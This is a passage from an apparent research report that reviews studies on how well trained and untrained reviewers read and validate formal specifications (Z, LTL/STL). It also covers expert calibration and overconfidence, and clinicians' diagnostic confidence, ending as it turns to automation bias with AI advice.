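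Meaningful names seemed to help in the experiment on "if" rules. Half of the participants saw realistic systems such as the reactor and got 90% right, while the other half saw rules about colors and shapes and got 79% right. But in the project's other experiments, the group with abstract material did better on many of the tasks. Familiar content can help readers follow a rule, but it can also lead them to accept a conclusion because it is believable.

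### What experience was worth

In the same experiment, people with more experience of Z made fewer errors. Accuracy correlated at 0.41 with years of using Z and at 0.45 with self-rated expertise. Both correlations are higher than the 0.279 that Siu and colleagues found in the first robot experiment, as one might expect when the test uses the notation people were trained in. They are imprecise because there were only 40 participants, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.11 to 0.64 for years and 0.16 to 0.67 for self-ratings.

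Most of the benefit of learning Z seems to come early. Vinter and colleagues fitted a model that uses self-rated expertise, the type of inference and the type of material to predict whether a person will answer correctly. In this model, a novice's odds of being right are about a sixth of an expert's. People who called themselves "proficient" did practically as well as experts, with an odds ratio of 0.98, although the uncertainty range is about 0.4 to 2.4. Learning Z properly clearly helped, but the data can't show whether going from proficient to expert helped further.

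The wording of a specification could matter more than the reader's expertise. Vinter and colleagues illustrate their model with a missile system that follows the rule "if the current position differs from the target, report a miss". A reader who learns that the system reported a hit should conclude, by modus tollens, that the position matches the target. Under their model, an expert has a 4.4% chance of failing to reach that conclusion. They then reword the rule as the logically equivalent "if the system reports a hit, the position matches the target", which requires only modus ponens. With this wording, even a novice has only a 2.9% chance of failing under the model.

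These predictions come from a rough model that accounts for 18% of the variation in the answers. It classifies 87.8% of the answers correctly, compared with about 85% for predicting a right answer every time. Vinter (1998) also supports the general point, concluding in *Evaluating formal specifications* that reasoning varied with the grammar of the specification as well as with the reader's experience.

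Trained readers also tended to make the same mistakes. In a pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that project teams may overlook such errors in peer review. If two reviewers are prone to the same misreading, the second approval adds much less assurance than it appears to.

### Misconceptions about temporal logic

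Linear temporal logic (LTL) is closely related to STL. It has the same "always", "eventually" and "until", but it counts steps instead of using time intervals, with X meaning "in the next step". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing it. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed.

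The team tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods or verification. The tasks were to decide whether a given trace (a sequence of states) satisfied a formula, to translate a formula into English, and to write a formula for an English sentence. The table shows how often each group made errors. The percentages in its first row are the number of errors Greenman and colleagues list divided by the number of answers.

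| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one trace against a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The researchers did better on every task, but their advantage in reading formulas could be due to chance, as they made only about 13 errors in 87 answers. Their advantage in writing formulas is clearer. Greenman and colleagues had reworded some of the English sentences after the first group of students misunderstood them, which might have made the researchers' questions easier. The rewording probably isn't the main reason for the researchers' advantage, because the 2022 students took the test after it and still got 47% wrong.

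For validation, the differences between tasks matter more than those between groups. The researchers could nearly always tell whether a single trace satisfied a formula, but they were much less reliable at describing everything a formula required. This comparison is only approximate because the tasks used different formulas, but it fits the suspicion that people in the robot experiments could check one plan correctly and still misjudge the specification.

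Two of the researchers' errors show how this happens. The first involves reading the formula

Red => X(X(X(Red)))

which means that *if the red light is on at the start*, it will be on three steps later. Four researchers read it as a rule about every moment, so that *whenever* the light is on, it will be on three steps later. That would need an "always" at the front. They had added a requirement that the formula doesn't contain, and a reviewer who did the same would think that a loose specification was strict.

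The second error came up in writing. Participants had to express "the red light is on in exactly one state", and one researcher wrote a formula equivalent to

F(Red AND X(G(NOT Red)))

This says that at some moment the light is on and from the next step onward it stays off. Now suppose that the light is on at step 1, off at step 2, on again at step 3 and off forever after. The formula is true because step 3 meets the description, yet the light was on twice. The researcher was evidently thinking of the *first* time the light comes on, whereas F allows any time. A correct version is

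(NOT Red) U (Red AND X(G(NOT Red)))

where U means "until", so the light must stay off until the one moment when it is on. Four of the researchers' answers showed this kind of misunderstanding, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

### Noticing what is missing

In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about mathematical symbols, 83% of those that required interpreting a single "if" rule, and 66% of those in which one "if" rule contained another.

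The students did worst, at 63%, on incomplete operations, which don't specify what should happen in every situation. One example was an add operation whose conditions did not cover every case. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that the students knew Z sufficiently well, which is fair and makes the last result more worrying. The robot specification that never mentioned the guards had the same kind of defect.

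### Feeling that one has understood

Readers can also think they have understood a specification when they haven't. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson gave 12 graduate students, six in computer science and six in aeronautics, several versions of specifications from aerospace systems. Each version described the same behavior in a different notation.

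All 12 participants said that hierarchical specifications, which group related states together, were easier to read than flat ones. But half of them misread the hierarchical versions without realizing it, making errors they did not make with the equivalent flat versions. Seven participants also ranked the version with "internal events" (signals that one part of a specification sends to another) as more readable, but 11 of the 12 failed to edit it correctly. Zimmerman and colleagues regarded participants' opinions as in some respects a more important measure of readability than their answers, but the answers matter more to anyone who relies on a reviewer's approval.

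Familiarity with the notation made participants faster in this experiment. The computer scientists took about three hours and the aeronautics students almost four, but the two groups were about equally accurate. With only six people in each group, a real difference in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

Engineers at Bosch showed a similar gap between feeling and performance. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues gave 13 engineers with some knowledge of formal methods the output of a model checker, a program that searches for ways a system could violate its specification and returns any violation it finds as a counterexample. The engineers had to work out which parts of an airbag system's specification were inconsistent with each other. Although the researchers had highlighted the inconsistent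 parts in the output, only four engineers identified all of them and one identified some.

How overconfident the engineers were depends on the question. Nine of the 13 agreed that the output allowed them to understand the inconsistency, but only four fully identified it, so at least five of those nine had not. When the researchers asked whether they thought they had understood the output, six answered "probably" or better, which is closer to the four who succeeded.

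The engineers then worked on a more complex steering system, with a plain-language explanation of the problem. Twelve now thought they understood the problem, nine fully identified the inconsistent specifications, and nine proposed a correct fix. The explanation probably helped, but the study had no control group and the engineers had already practiced on the airbag system. Even with the explanation, at least three engineers who thought they understood the problem did not propose a correct fix.

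In a separate survey of 41 Bosch engineers, five of the 11 who rated themselves experts in formal methods said that formal notation was hard to understand, and three said it was easy. One of the experts, a safety engineer, said of temporal formulas, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

### The case for relying on experts

There is still a good case for preferring a trained reviewer. More experienced users of Z made fewer errors, and LTL researchers outperformed students, especially at writing formulas. A reviewer who can write a correct formula for an intended behavior can use software to compare it with the proposed specification. Participants in the experiments also lacked much of what experts use at work. Greenman and colleagues point out that their participants had no concrete system in view and no solver to test their answers, although a tool won't catch a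 mistake if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

Zimmerman and colleagues, from Leveson's research group, make a stronger claim. They expect human experts, rather than automated tools, to find the most significant errors and omissions in specifications. They base this on their experience analyzing specifications for complex systems, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They argue that only a person can judge, for example, whether a specification includes every condition under which an aircraft must move its elevator (the control surface that pitches the nose up or down) to stay stable.

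This is a strong argument for human review, but it favors experts in the subject over experts in formal methods. Knowing when an aircraft's elevator has to move requires aerodynamics, and the group wanted to make specifications readable for people who have that knowledge but little training in logic. The claim also compares experts with tools, not with novices, and it rests on professional experience, so we can't tell from it how many serious errors the experts missed.

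*Making Formal Methods Practical*, by Zimmerman, Rodriguez and others in the same group, describes a larger project in which aerospace students spent about eight person-months specifying a flight control system similar to that of the MD-11 airliner. The students found the specification easy to understand in reasonable chunks, but keeping an accurate mental model of the whole system was "a challenging, if not impossible, task". None of the experiments in this section tested anything of that size, which suggests that they could miss a good deal.

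### Confidence in individual answers

These studies provide more evidence about accuracy than about resolution, because measuring resolution requires a confidence rating for each answer. Vinter and colleagues report no such ratings for their experiment on "if" rules. Participants in the readability experiment gave opinions about whole notations, and those in the Bosch study were asked how well they understood the output as a whole. Greenman and colleagues asked their students how confident they were, but analyzed only the types of error, not whether the students were less confident when they made them.

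In the Z experiment, participants' self-ratings predicted their accuracy about as well as years of experience did, which is a small piece of evidence that people had a reasonable idea of how good they were in general. This helps in choosing between reviewers, but not in deciding which of one reviewer's approvals to trust.

Research on mathematicians comes closer to the missing comparison. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they judged whether short proofs were valid. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently looking for the unstated reason why one line followed from another. The students spent proportionately more time on surface features. Checking how lines connect is a skill one would want in an expert reviewer, but the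 mathematicians still did not always agree on which proofs were valid.

In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) followed this up by having 109 research mathematicians each judge the same short argument from undergraduate calculus and rate their confidence. About a quarter accepted it as a valid proof, and the rest, who rejected it, were more confident on average. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds.

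If the majority was right, the people who were wrong were also less sure, so confidence was informative here. However, each participant judged only one argument, so the result compares different people and can't show whether any one mathematician is more confident when right than when wrong.

It is also unclear whether the minority was wrong. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. If so, there is no agreed answer to score anyone's confidence against. Validation can have the same problem, because two experts may read a specification the same way and still disagree about whether the behavior it allows is acceptable.

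## Why knowledge and self-knowledge can come apart

People may feel sure of an answer because they have strong evidence for it, or simply because the subject feels familiar. Whether training makes confidence more informative depends on which of these sources of confidence it strengthens and on what causes the mistakes that remain. Signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from noisy evidence, shows the difference clearly.

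### Errors from weak evidence

Suppose that half of all specifications are valid. A reviewer who studies one forms an impression, which the model represents as a number x. A positive x favors "valid", a negative x favors "invalid", and the impression feels clearer the further x is from zero. x is normally distributed with a mean of +d′/2 for valid specifications and −d′/2 for invalid ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

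The reviewer answers "valid" when x is above zero and "invalid" when it is below. They say they are "sure" when x is more than 1 away from zero.

The distance between the curves, d′ ("d-prime"), measures skill. In this model

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To give a sense of scale, *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic* reports an average d′ of 1.67 for people judging whether statements about Covid were true, and 1.05 for statements about science in general. By this formula, those values correspond to about 80% and 70% accuracy.

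The upper half of the table shows what happens as skill increases. The lower half adds a complication that the next part explains.

| | Beginner (d′ = 0.77) | Trained reviewer (d′ = 1.68) | Expert (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak evidence only** | | | |
| Accuracy | 65% | 80% | 93% |
| Right answers rated "sure" | 41% | 55% | 74% |
| Wrong answers rated "sure" | 24% | 16% | 9% |
| "Sure" answers that are right | 76% | 93% | 99% |
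| **With a misconception on 15% of cases** | | | |
| Accuracy | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| Right answers rated "sure" | 40% | 53% | 73% |
| Wrong answers rated "sure" | 28% | 32% | 55% |
| "Sure" answers that are right | 68% | 80% | 84% |

When weak evidence is the only cause of error, skill improves both accuracy and resolution. It moves the two curves apart, so an impression rarely lands on the wrong side of zero, and when one does, it is usually close enough to zero that the expert feels doubtful. Such an expert would be very good to rely on, because they would make few mistakes and be unsure about most of them.

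### Errors from a misconception

Suppose 15% of specifications contain something that every reviewer misreads, and the misreading feels as clear as a correct reading would. In those cases, the reviewer's impression is on the wrong side of zero as reliably as it is normally on the right side.

The reader who approved F[0,30](at goal) after picturing one winning plan made this kind of error. A more skilled reader would confirm more quickly and clearly that the plan satisfies the formula and wins, and so would be more confident in the wrong answer.

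In the lower half of the table, the expert is still the most accurate of the three but is "sure" about 55% of their errors, compared with 28% for the beginner. Training has removed most of the hesitant mistakes and left the confident ones. The expert's "sure" answers are right 84% of the time, barely above their 80% overall. If d′ rose further, almost every remaining error would come from the misconception, and the expert would be about as sure when wrong as when right.

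This result assumes that training has no effect on the misconception. A course that taught people to search for losing plans would reduce the 15% and bring the expert closer to the upper half of the table. Ordinary training in logic may not do that, because some researchers who work with temporal logic still misread where a formula's "always" applies.

People can hold misconceptions with confidence. The psychologist David Dunning gave an example in a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026). His team asked Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. They were about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% correctly chose winter. Random guessing would have got 25%. People did worse because most had a plausible theory, that summer is warm because the Sun is nearer, which led them to the same wrong answer.

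*Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* applies similar reasoning to puzzles that tempt people toward a wrong answer. It predicts that confidence will distinguish right from wrong answers less well on these puzzles than on general-knowledge questions, where people either know a fact or don't and no false intuition misleads them. Both situations arise when people check specifications. Someone who has forgotten what "until" means will probably notice the gap, but may feel no difficulty when mistaking "some plan wins" for "every plan wins."

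### Confidence from familiarity

Knowing a field can also make a person more confident about every answer, regardless of the evidence. In the model, this lowers the threshold for saying "sure". If the trained reviewer in the upper half of the table needed an impression only 0.5 from zero, instead of 1, they would be "sure" of 79% of their right answers and 45% of their wrong ones, up from 55% and 16%. Their accuracy would stay at 80%. The extra confidence would not help a colleague decide which answers to recheck.

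Psychologists study this feeling by asking people how well they know a list of terms, some of them invented. Claiming to know an invented term is called overclaiming. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance claimed to know more invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to a subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology.

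In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms. Comparisons of experts and novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported this, as did an experiment that manipulated expertise. They describe the protection as modest, and it was greatest among people who saw themselves as experts, who are otherwise the most likely to overclaim.

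So feeling like an expert and being one have opposite effects on calibration, and a study that measures expertise by self-rating, as the robot experiments did, confounds the two.

A little education may raise people's sense of expertise faster than their knowledge. *Learning More Than You Can Know* compared students in an introductory finance class with those in a control class. After the course, the finance students claimed more familiarity with bogus finance terms. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with incentives in place. The researchers found the same pattern in a class on psychology and law. According to Patton and Dunning, 83% of students in that class expressed some knowledge of concepts the researchers had invented. Some of the difference remained two years later.

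A short tutorial on STL, like the one participants in the robot study read, might have a similar effect. However, claiming to recognize a term takes little effort and differs from approving a specification after studying it.

Knowledge can even contribute to mistakes. *Memory and truth* reviews several studies in which people made confident errors mainly on subjects they knew a lot about. In the same studies, people often said after learning the correct answer that they "knew it all along", and they were more likely to find it on a second guess even without feedback. An expert's confident error may therefore be easier to correct than a novice's guess, if something prompts the expert to look again. However, reading an objection did not change the minds of the mathematicians who kept accepting a disputed proof, though the disagreement may have been about standards.

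Familiarity is especially risky when the fault is an omission. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) proposes that confidence depends heavily on how people evaluate unknown or missing evidence. Someone who carefully reads "reach the goal within 30 steps" finds plenty of evidence about the goal and none about the guards. A reviewer who judges only what is written will find the specification clear and well formed, and someone fluent in the notation will find it even clearer.

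Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble their own field but work differently. Validation seems to be such a problem for logicians, because the symbols are familiar but the question is about what somebody wants. However, the paper is purely theoretical, and the robot experiments don't support its strongest prediction. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others in 2023 and no worse in 2024.

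### Experts' confidence when they are wrong

In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) tested whether experts are better at knowing what they don't know. They compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, usually defining experts by title or degree. Participants answered questions about the field and rated their certainty in each answer as a percentage.

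In *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, a commentary on the study, Dinerstein (2024) quotes one question from each field. The statistics question was whether p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis (the assumption of no effect) has a 3% chance of being true. It doesn't, because a p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Someone who learned the wrong definition will answer with confidence, unlike someone who has never studied statistics and can only guess.

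Han and Dunning found that experts were less overconfident overall than nonexperts and more confident in their correct answers, but at least as confident as nonexperts in their wrong ones. Experts' resolution was low and similar to that of nonexperts. The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, says in a summary that experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right.

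This is close to what the model predicts when a misconception survives training, which is that people become more confident in their right answers but no less confident in their wrong ones. But two features of the comparison make it less damaging to experts than it first appears.

Experts and nonexperts get different questions wrong. Many of a nonexpert's errors are guesses, which people usually make with low confidence, but an expert guesses less often. Having fewer guesses among the errors raises their average confidence, even if no expert has become more confident in any particular mistake. A colleague who relies on the expert still gets less warning per error, but the reason would be that the expert makes fewer of the errors that are easy to spot.

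Resolution scores are also hard to compare between people with different accuracy, because the resolution term in the Brier score cannot exceed h(1 − h), where h is the share of answers that are right. The limit is 0.24 for someone who gets 60% right and 0.09 for someone who gets 90% right. Experts who match nonexperts on this measure could therefore be achieving a larger share of their maximum.

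People can also get better at estimating quantities without becoming better calibrated. Suppose the errors in a beginner's estimates of a system's response time have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and the beginner gives ranges of ±20 milliseconds that are supposed to contain the answer 90% of the time. They will contain it about 68% of the time. If an expert's errors have a standard deviation of only 10 milliseconds but the expert gives ranges of ±10 milliseconds, those ranges will also contain the answer about 68% of the time. The expert's estimates are much more useful, but the expert is just as overconfident because the ranges shrank in proportion to the errors.

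### Judging one's own comprehension

A reviewer has to judge both whether a specification is valid and whether they have understood it. For almost 20 years, researchers cited a 1987 experiment by Glenberg and Epstein as evidence that experts are worse than novices at telling whether they have understood a text. In *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) found more than 100 citations of the claim but no replication.

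Glenberg and Epstein had students read texts on music and physics, predict whether they could answer a question on each, and then take the test. They measured how well each student's predictions matched the results, and fitted an equation for each subject:

- match for physics texts = 0.37 − 0.021 × music courses − 0.117 × physics courses
- match for music texts = 0.10 − 0.025 × music courses + 0.012 × physics courses

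The −0.117 is weak evidence that studying physics made students worse at judging their understanding of physics. Glenberg and Epstein tested only whether it differed from the +0.012 in the other equation, and Jee and colleagues point out that this doesn't show it differs from zero. Studying music had no comparable effect on judgments about music. Each text also had just one true-or-false question, which is an unreliable test of comprehension.

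Jee and colleagues ran a modified version with baseball, which gave them a wide range of expertise among ordinary students. Participants read five texts on baseball, such as one on why curve balls curve, and five on general subjects. After each text, they predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly. The study measured their knowledge of baseball with a separate test rather than self-ratings, and had usable data from 98 people.

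Students who knew more about baseball understood the texts better (a correlation of 0.61) and expected to do better (0.54). But knowledge had almost no relation to whether they could tell which texts they had understood best (−0.076, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.27 to 0.12, which rules out a large effect in either direction). This ability to tell the texts apart is the counterpart of resolution, and it was low overall, averaging 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

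Knowledge did help students predict how many questions they would get right (0.25), which is closer to calibration. The improvement may not carry over to validation, because the students were underconfident. On average they expected to answer 2.5 questions per text correctly but answered 3.1. The published correlations imply that students one standard deviation higher in baseball knowledge scored about 0.5 questions higher and expected to score about 0.6 higher. Expectations therefore rose slightly faster with knowledge than scores did, narrowing the gap between them. In an overconfident group, the same pattern would have widened the gap.

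### Solving problems with AI help

When AI contributes to an answer, a person can no longer judge their own performance from the quality of the result. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two preregistered studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants worked on logical reasoning problems like those on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In the first study, people who used a large language model scored about 3 points above a normative baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

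Without AI, weaker performers usually overestimate themselves the most. With AI, better performers lost some or all of their usual advantage in self-assessment. Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the output, and that AI makes that output look good whether or not they understand it.

Other experiments Koch reviews suggest a similar mechanism. In one with 301 participants, longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another, people's confidence in their own judgments followed an AI system's stated confidence, and the effect continued after they stopped using the system. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a formula could gain confidence in the same way. However, none of these experiments involved formal specifications. An explanation that points out a losing plan would also probably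 help more than one that is merely long.

### Does skill bring self-knowledge?

There is a strong argument that skill should improve self-assessment. In 1999, Kruger and Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of logical reasoning, grammar and humor greatly overestimated how they compared with others, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. Their explanation was that recognizing a good answer takes much the same skill as producing one. If so, teaching people to reason better should also teach them to recognize when they have reasoned badly. Gizmodo Australia reports that in the original studies, the effect disappeared after poor performers received a training packet that helped them grade themselves.

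Critics reply that much of this Dunning-Kruger effect is regression to the mean. If people had no idea how they ranked, they might all guess that they were better than 60% of the others. The bottom quarter, whose true average rank is 12.5%, would then overestimate by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average is 87.5%, would underestimate by 27.5. A graph would look like the Dunning-Kruger effect, although everyone was equally unaware of their rank. Mars regards the effect as largely an artifact of this kind. Dunning answered in his talk that researchers have established ways to correct for the problem and have used them to examine the effect.

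Asking people to rate their confidence in each answer avoids much of this dispute, because researchers can compare each person's ratings for right and wrong answers. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* used this approach with a knowledge test. People who scored higher were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Those who scored lower had fairly low confidence throughout, so they were not overconfident, but they lacked insight into which of their answers were right.

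That is good evidence that knowledge and self-knowledge can improve together, and it matches the upper half of the table. But it conflicts with Han and Dunning's result for wrong answers, perhaps because people made different kinds of mistakes on the tests. People tend to feel unsure when they are missing facts, but not when they are relying on a mistaken theory.

The hard-easy effect complicates both sides of the argument. People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they are often underconfident on easy ones. Someone who reports 75% confidence on every question is overconfident by 20 points on questions they get right 55% of the time and underconfident by 20 points on those they get right 95% of the time. Questions that are hard for novices are often easy for experts, so experts can look better calibrated because the test was easier for them. Dinerstein reports that when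 Han and Dunning accounted for difficulty, experts lost their advantage in calibration and were more overconfident than the public.

Whether to make that adjustment depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to know how far to trust an expert on ordinary cases should use the unadjusted figures, because those cases are easier for the expert. The adjusted figures are a better guide to unusual cases, where the expert has no such advantage. The first robot experiment was hard for nearly everyone, with an average score of 45%, so some of the overconfidence in it may reflect the difficulty of the task more than formal methods.

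Knowledge may also make people less inclined to call a statement true. Dunning's team showed one group scientific statements, such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat", and showed another group the same statements reversed. If people had no bias toward answering "true", the shares who called a statement and its reverse true should average 50%. For most pairs the average was well above that, so people tended to accept whichever version they read. Patton and Dunning report that people who knew more about science were somewhat better at recognizing true statements and much better at rejecting false ones.

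This is encouraging, because affirmation bias in the first robot experiment was a similar failure to reject. But a knowledgeable person can recognize a false statement about calories because it contradicts something they have learned. Reviewers have no such contradiction to help them notice that a specification leaves out the guards.

### Whether specification checking teaches good judgment

Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that psychologists who distrust expert judgment and those who defend it now largely agree. In a much-cited 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on biases, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled practitioners, set out two conditions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them by saying that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough for people to learn and the expert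 has had prolonged practice with feedback.

Reading formal notation meets both conditions well. Symbols have fixed meanings, the same misreadings recur, and learners can use software to check immediately whether a plan satisfies a formula. Practice should therefore make people better at translating formulas and at noticing when they have mistranslated one.

Validation only partly meets the first condition. Some faults are regular enough to learn, such as omitting a safety requirement or using "eventually" where the first occurrence matters. People's goals for a system vary much more. A reviewer who has learned what a warehouse robot should avoid may not know what matters on a hospital ward, even though both specifications use the same logic.

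The greater problem is that reviewers get poor feedback on their decisions. Suppose a reviewer approves a specification that is too loose, and it leads to a failure in one mission out of 1,000. The chance of at least one failure in the first 100 missions is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The bad approval will therefore still look correct after 100 missions about 90% of the time, and the reviewer may become more confident for the wrong reason. Reviewers learn even less from rejections, because the team rewrites the specification and no one finds out whether the original would have caused trouble.

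Simulation can provide quicker feedback. A planner that looks for the shortest route will soon send the robot past a guard if the specification allows it. But the simulation must include guards, and someone must recognize the result as a failure, which requires the same knowledge of intent as the original review. Practice on specifications with known faults would give faster and more complete feedback, but only on the kinds of fault the trainers thought to include.

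Some reviewers may also use feedback poorly. Albert Mannes and Don Moore asked people to estimate uncertain quantities. As the Association for Psychological Science reports in *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, the more confident participants were, the less they adjusted their estimates after learning how accurate they had been.

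## Clinical studies of diagnostic confidence

Like specification reviewers, doctors make difficult judgments that other people will act on, and they may find out late, or never, whether they were right. Researchers have compared doctors' confidence with their accuracy at every stage from student to professor, and these studies provide much more evidence than the few experiments on formal specifications.

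In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung review 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students rated their confidence in a diagnosis. They conclude that confidence was not well calibrated to accuracy, regardless of experience, but that experienced clinicians seem better at recognizing complex cases and adjusting their confidence accordingly. That would improve their resolution, even if they were overconfident on average.

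The conclusion about calibration rests on the 33 of 77 studies that analyzed it. Another 24 measured both confidence and accuracy but did not analyze how well they matched, and the remaining 20 did not report accuracy, mostly because they had no established diagnosis to score against. Aiyer and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies because they set out to map the field.

### Three measures of calibration

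The 33 studies are hard to pool because they measured calibration in different ways, and some used more than one:

- Thirteen subtracted accuracy from confidence, both as percentages.
- Eleven measured resolution.
- Thirteen used a correlation or regression between confidence and accuracy, either across one clinician's cases or across clinicians.

A correlation across clinicians compares different people, so it does not measure resolution.

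The same people can do badly on one measure and well on another. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026), anesthesiology residents (doctors in specialist training) answered 80.9% of the questions correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident, so they were underconfident by about 17 points. Yet their resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) was good, because their confident answers were right 90.8% of the time and the others 63.3%. Averaging a measure of underconfidence with a measure of resolution would produce a number with no clear meaning.

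Years of practice and tested knowledge may also affect confidence differently, which complicates studies of experience. In one study that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, medical students' calibration improved with years of education but not with medical knowledge. In another, residents' knowledge was not directly associated with calibration. Based on these and a third study, Aiyer and colleagues propose that accuracy depends more on knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. Three studies are limited evidence for a general model, but the model would explain how a long career could increase a clinician's confidence more than their accuracy.

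### Students, residents and faculty

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) compared 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. Each person read detailed summaries of nine difficult cases and listed possible diagnoses for each. A list counted as correct if it included the true diagnosis. Friedman and colleagues measured confidence indirectly, by asking how likely the person would be to seek help with the case.

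They called confidence and correctness "aligned" when a person was confident and right, or unsure and wrong. The table combines their figures with those in *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), a report in the magazine Today's Hospitalist. The students' accuracy and the last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
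|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence and correctness aligned | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Alignment corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.349 | 0.227 | 0.285 |
| Share of misaligned cases that were overconfident | 25% | 41% | 36% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses made with confidence | 7% | 27% | 26% |
| Share of confident diagnoses that were right | 63% | 59% | 68% |

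Faculty members' confidence did not match their correctness in 36% of cases. They were overconfident in 36% of those cases, or 13% of all cases. Since they were wrong in 50% of all cases, they were confident in 13 out of every 50 wrong diagnoses, or 26%.

The students' confidence matched their correctness best of the three groups, but they were wrong about three-quarters of the time. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the cases were too hard for the students and that the students knew it. Faculty were the most accurate, but they showed no doubt about roughly a quarter of their wrong diagnoses, compared with about one in 14 for the students. Han and Dunning's experts were similarly at least as confident as nonexperts when they were wrong.

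However, all three groups doubted a correct diagnosis more often than they trusted a wrong one. Such doubt can also do harm, because a doctor who seeks help with a correct diagnosis may be talked out of it.

In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026), students were the most overconfident group. They were less accurate than residents and board-certified dermatologists, but their confidence was not low enough to match. The format may explain why students compared less favorably here than in Friedman's study. The dermatology participants chose a diagnosis for each image, while Friedman's had to produce their own. Being unable to think of a convincing diagnosis is a strong hint that the case is too hard, but someone choosing from a list always has an answer to pick. Specification reviewers are closer to the dermatology students in this respect because they only have to answer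 "valid" or "invalid".

### Confidence on hard cases

*Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis* (Meyer and Singh, 2016) discusses an experiment that Ashley Meyer and colleagues published in 2013. 118 US general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists received the information in stages, starting with the patient's history, and rated their confidence at each stage.

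The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If a rating of 7.2 means roughly 72% confidence, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. This increase in overconfidence with difficulty is known as the hard-easy effect, and here it was strikingly large. A colleague would have had almost no warning from the confidence ratings alone that nearly every diagnosis of the harder cases was wrong.

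More confident internists also asked for fewer additional diagnostic tests, so overconfidence could stop them from getting the information that would correct them. But they requested more reference materials for the harder cases, which suggests some of them sensed the difficulty. The study included only two harder cases, so the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

The experiment didn't compare novices with experts, but Meyer and Singh report that, in further analysis, physicians in academic settings were better calibrated than others. They conjecture that teaching makes academic physicians examine their own reasoning, and that those in hospitals may learn sooner how difficult cases turned out. If they are right, how often a doctor gets feedback may matter more than how long the doctor has practiced.

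### Experience and wrong advice from AI

In recent trials, clinicians judged answers proposed by an AI system, which is closer to validating AI behavior than diagnosing from scratch is. The main risk is automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it.

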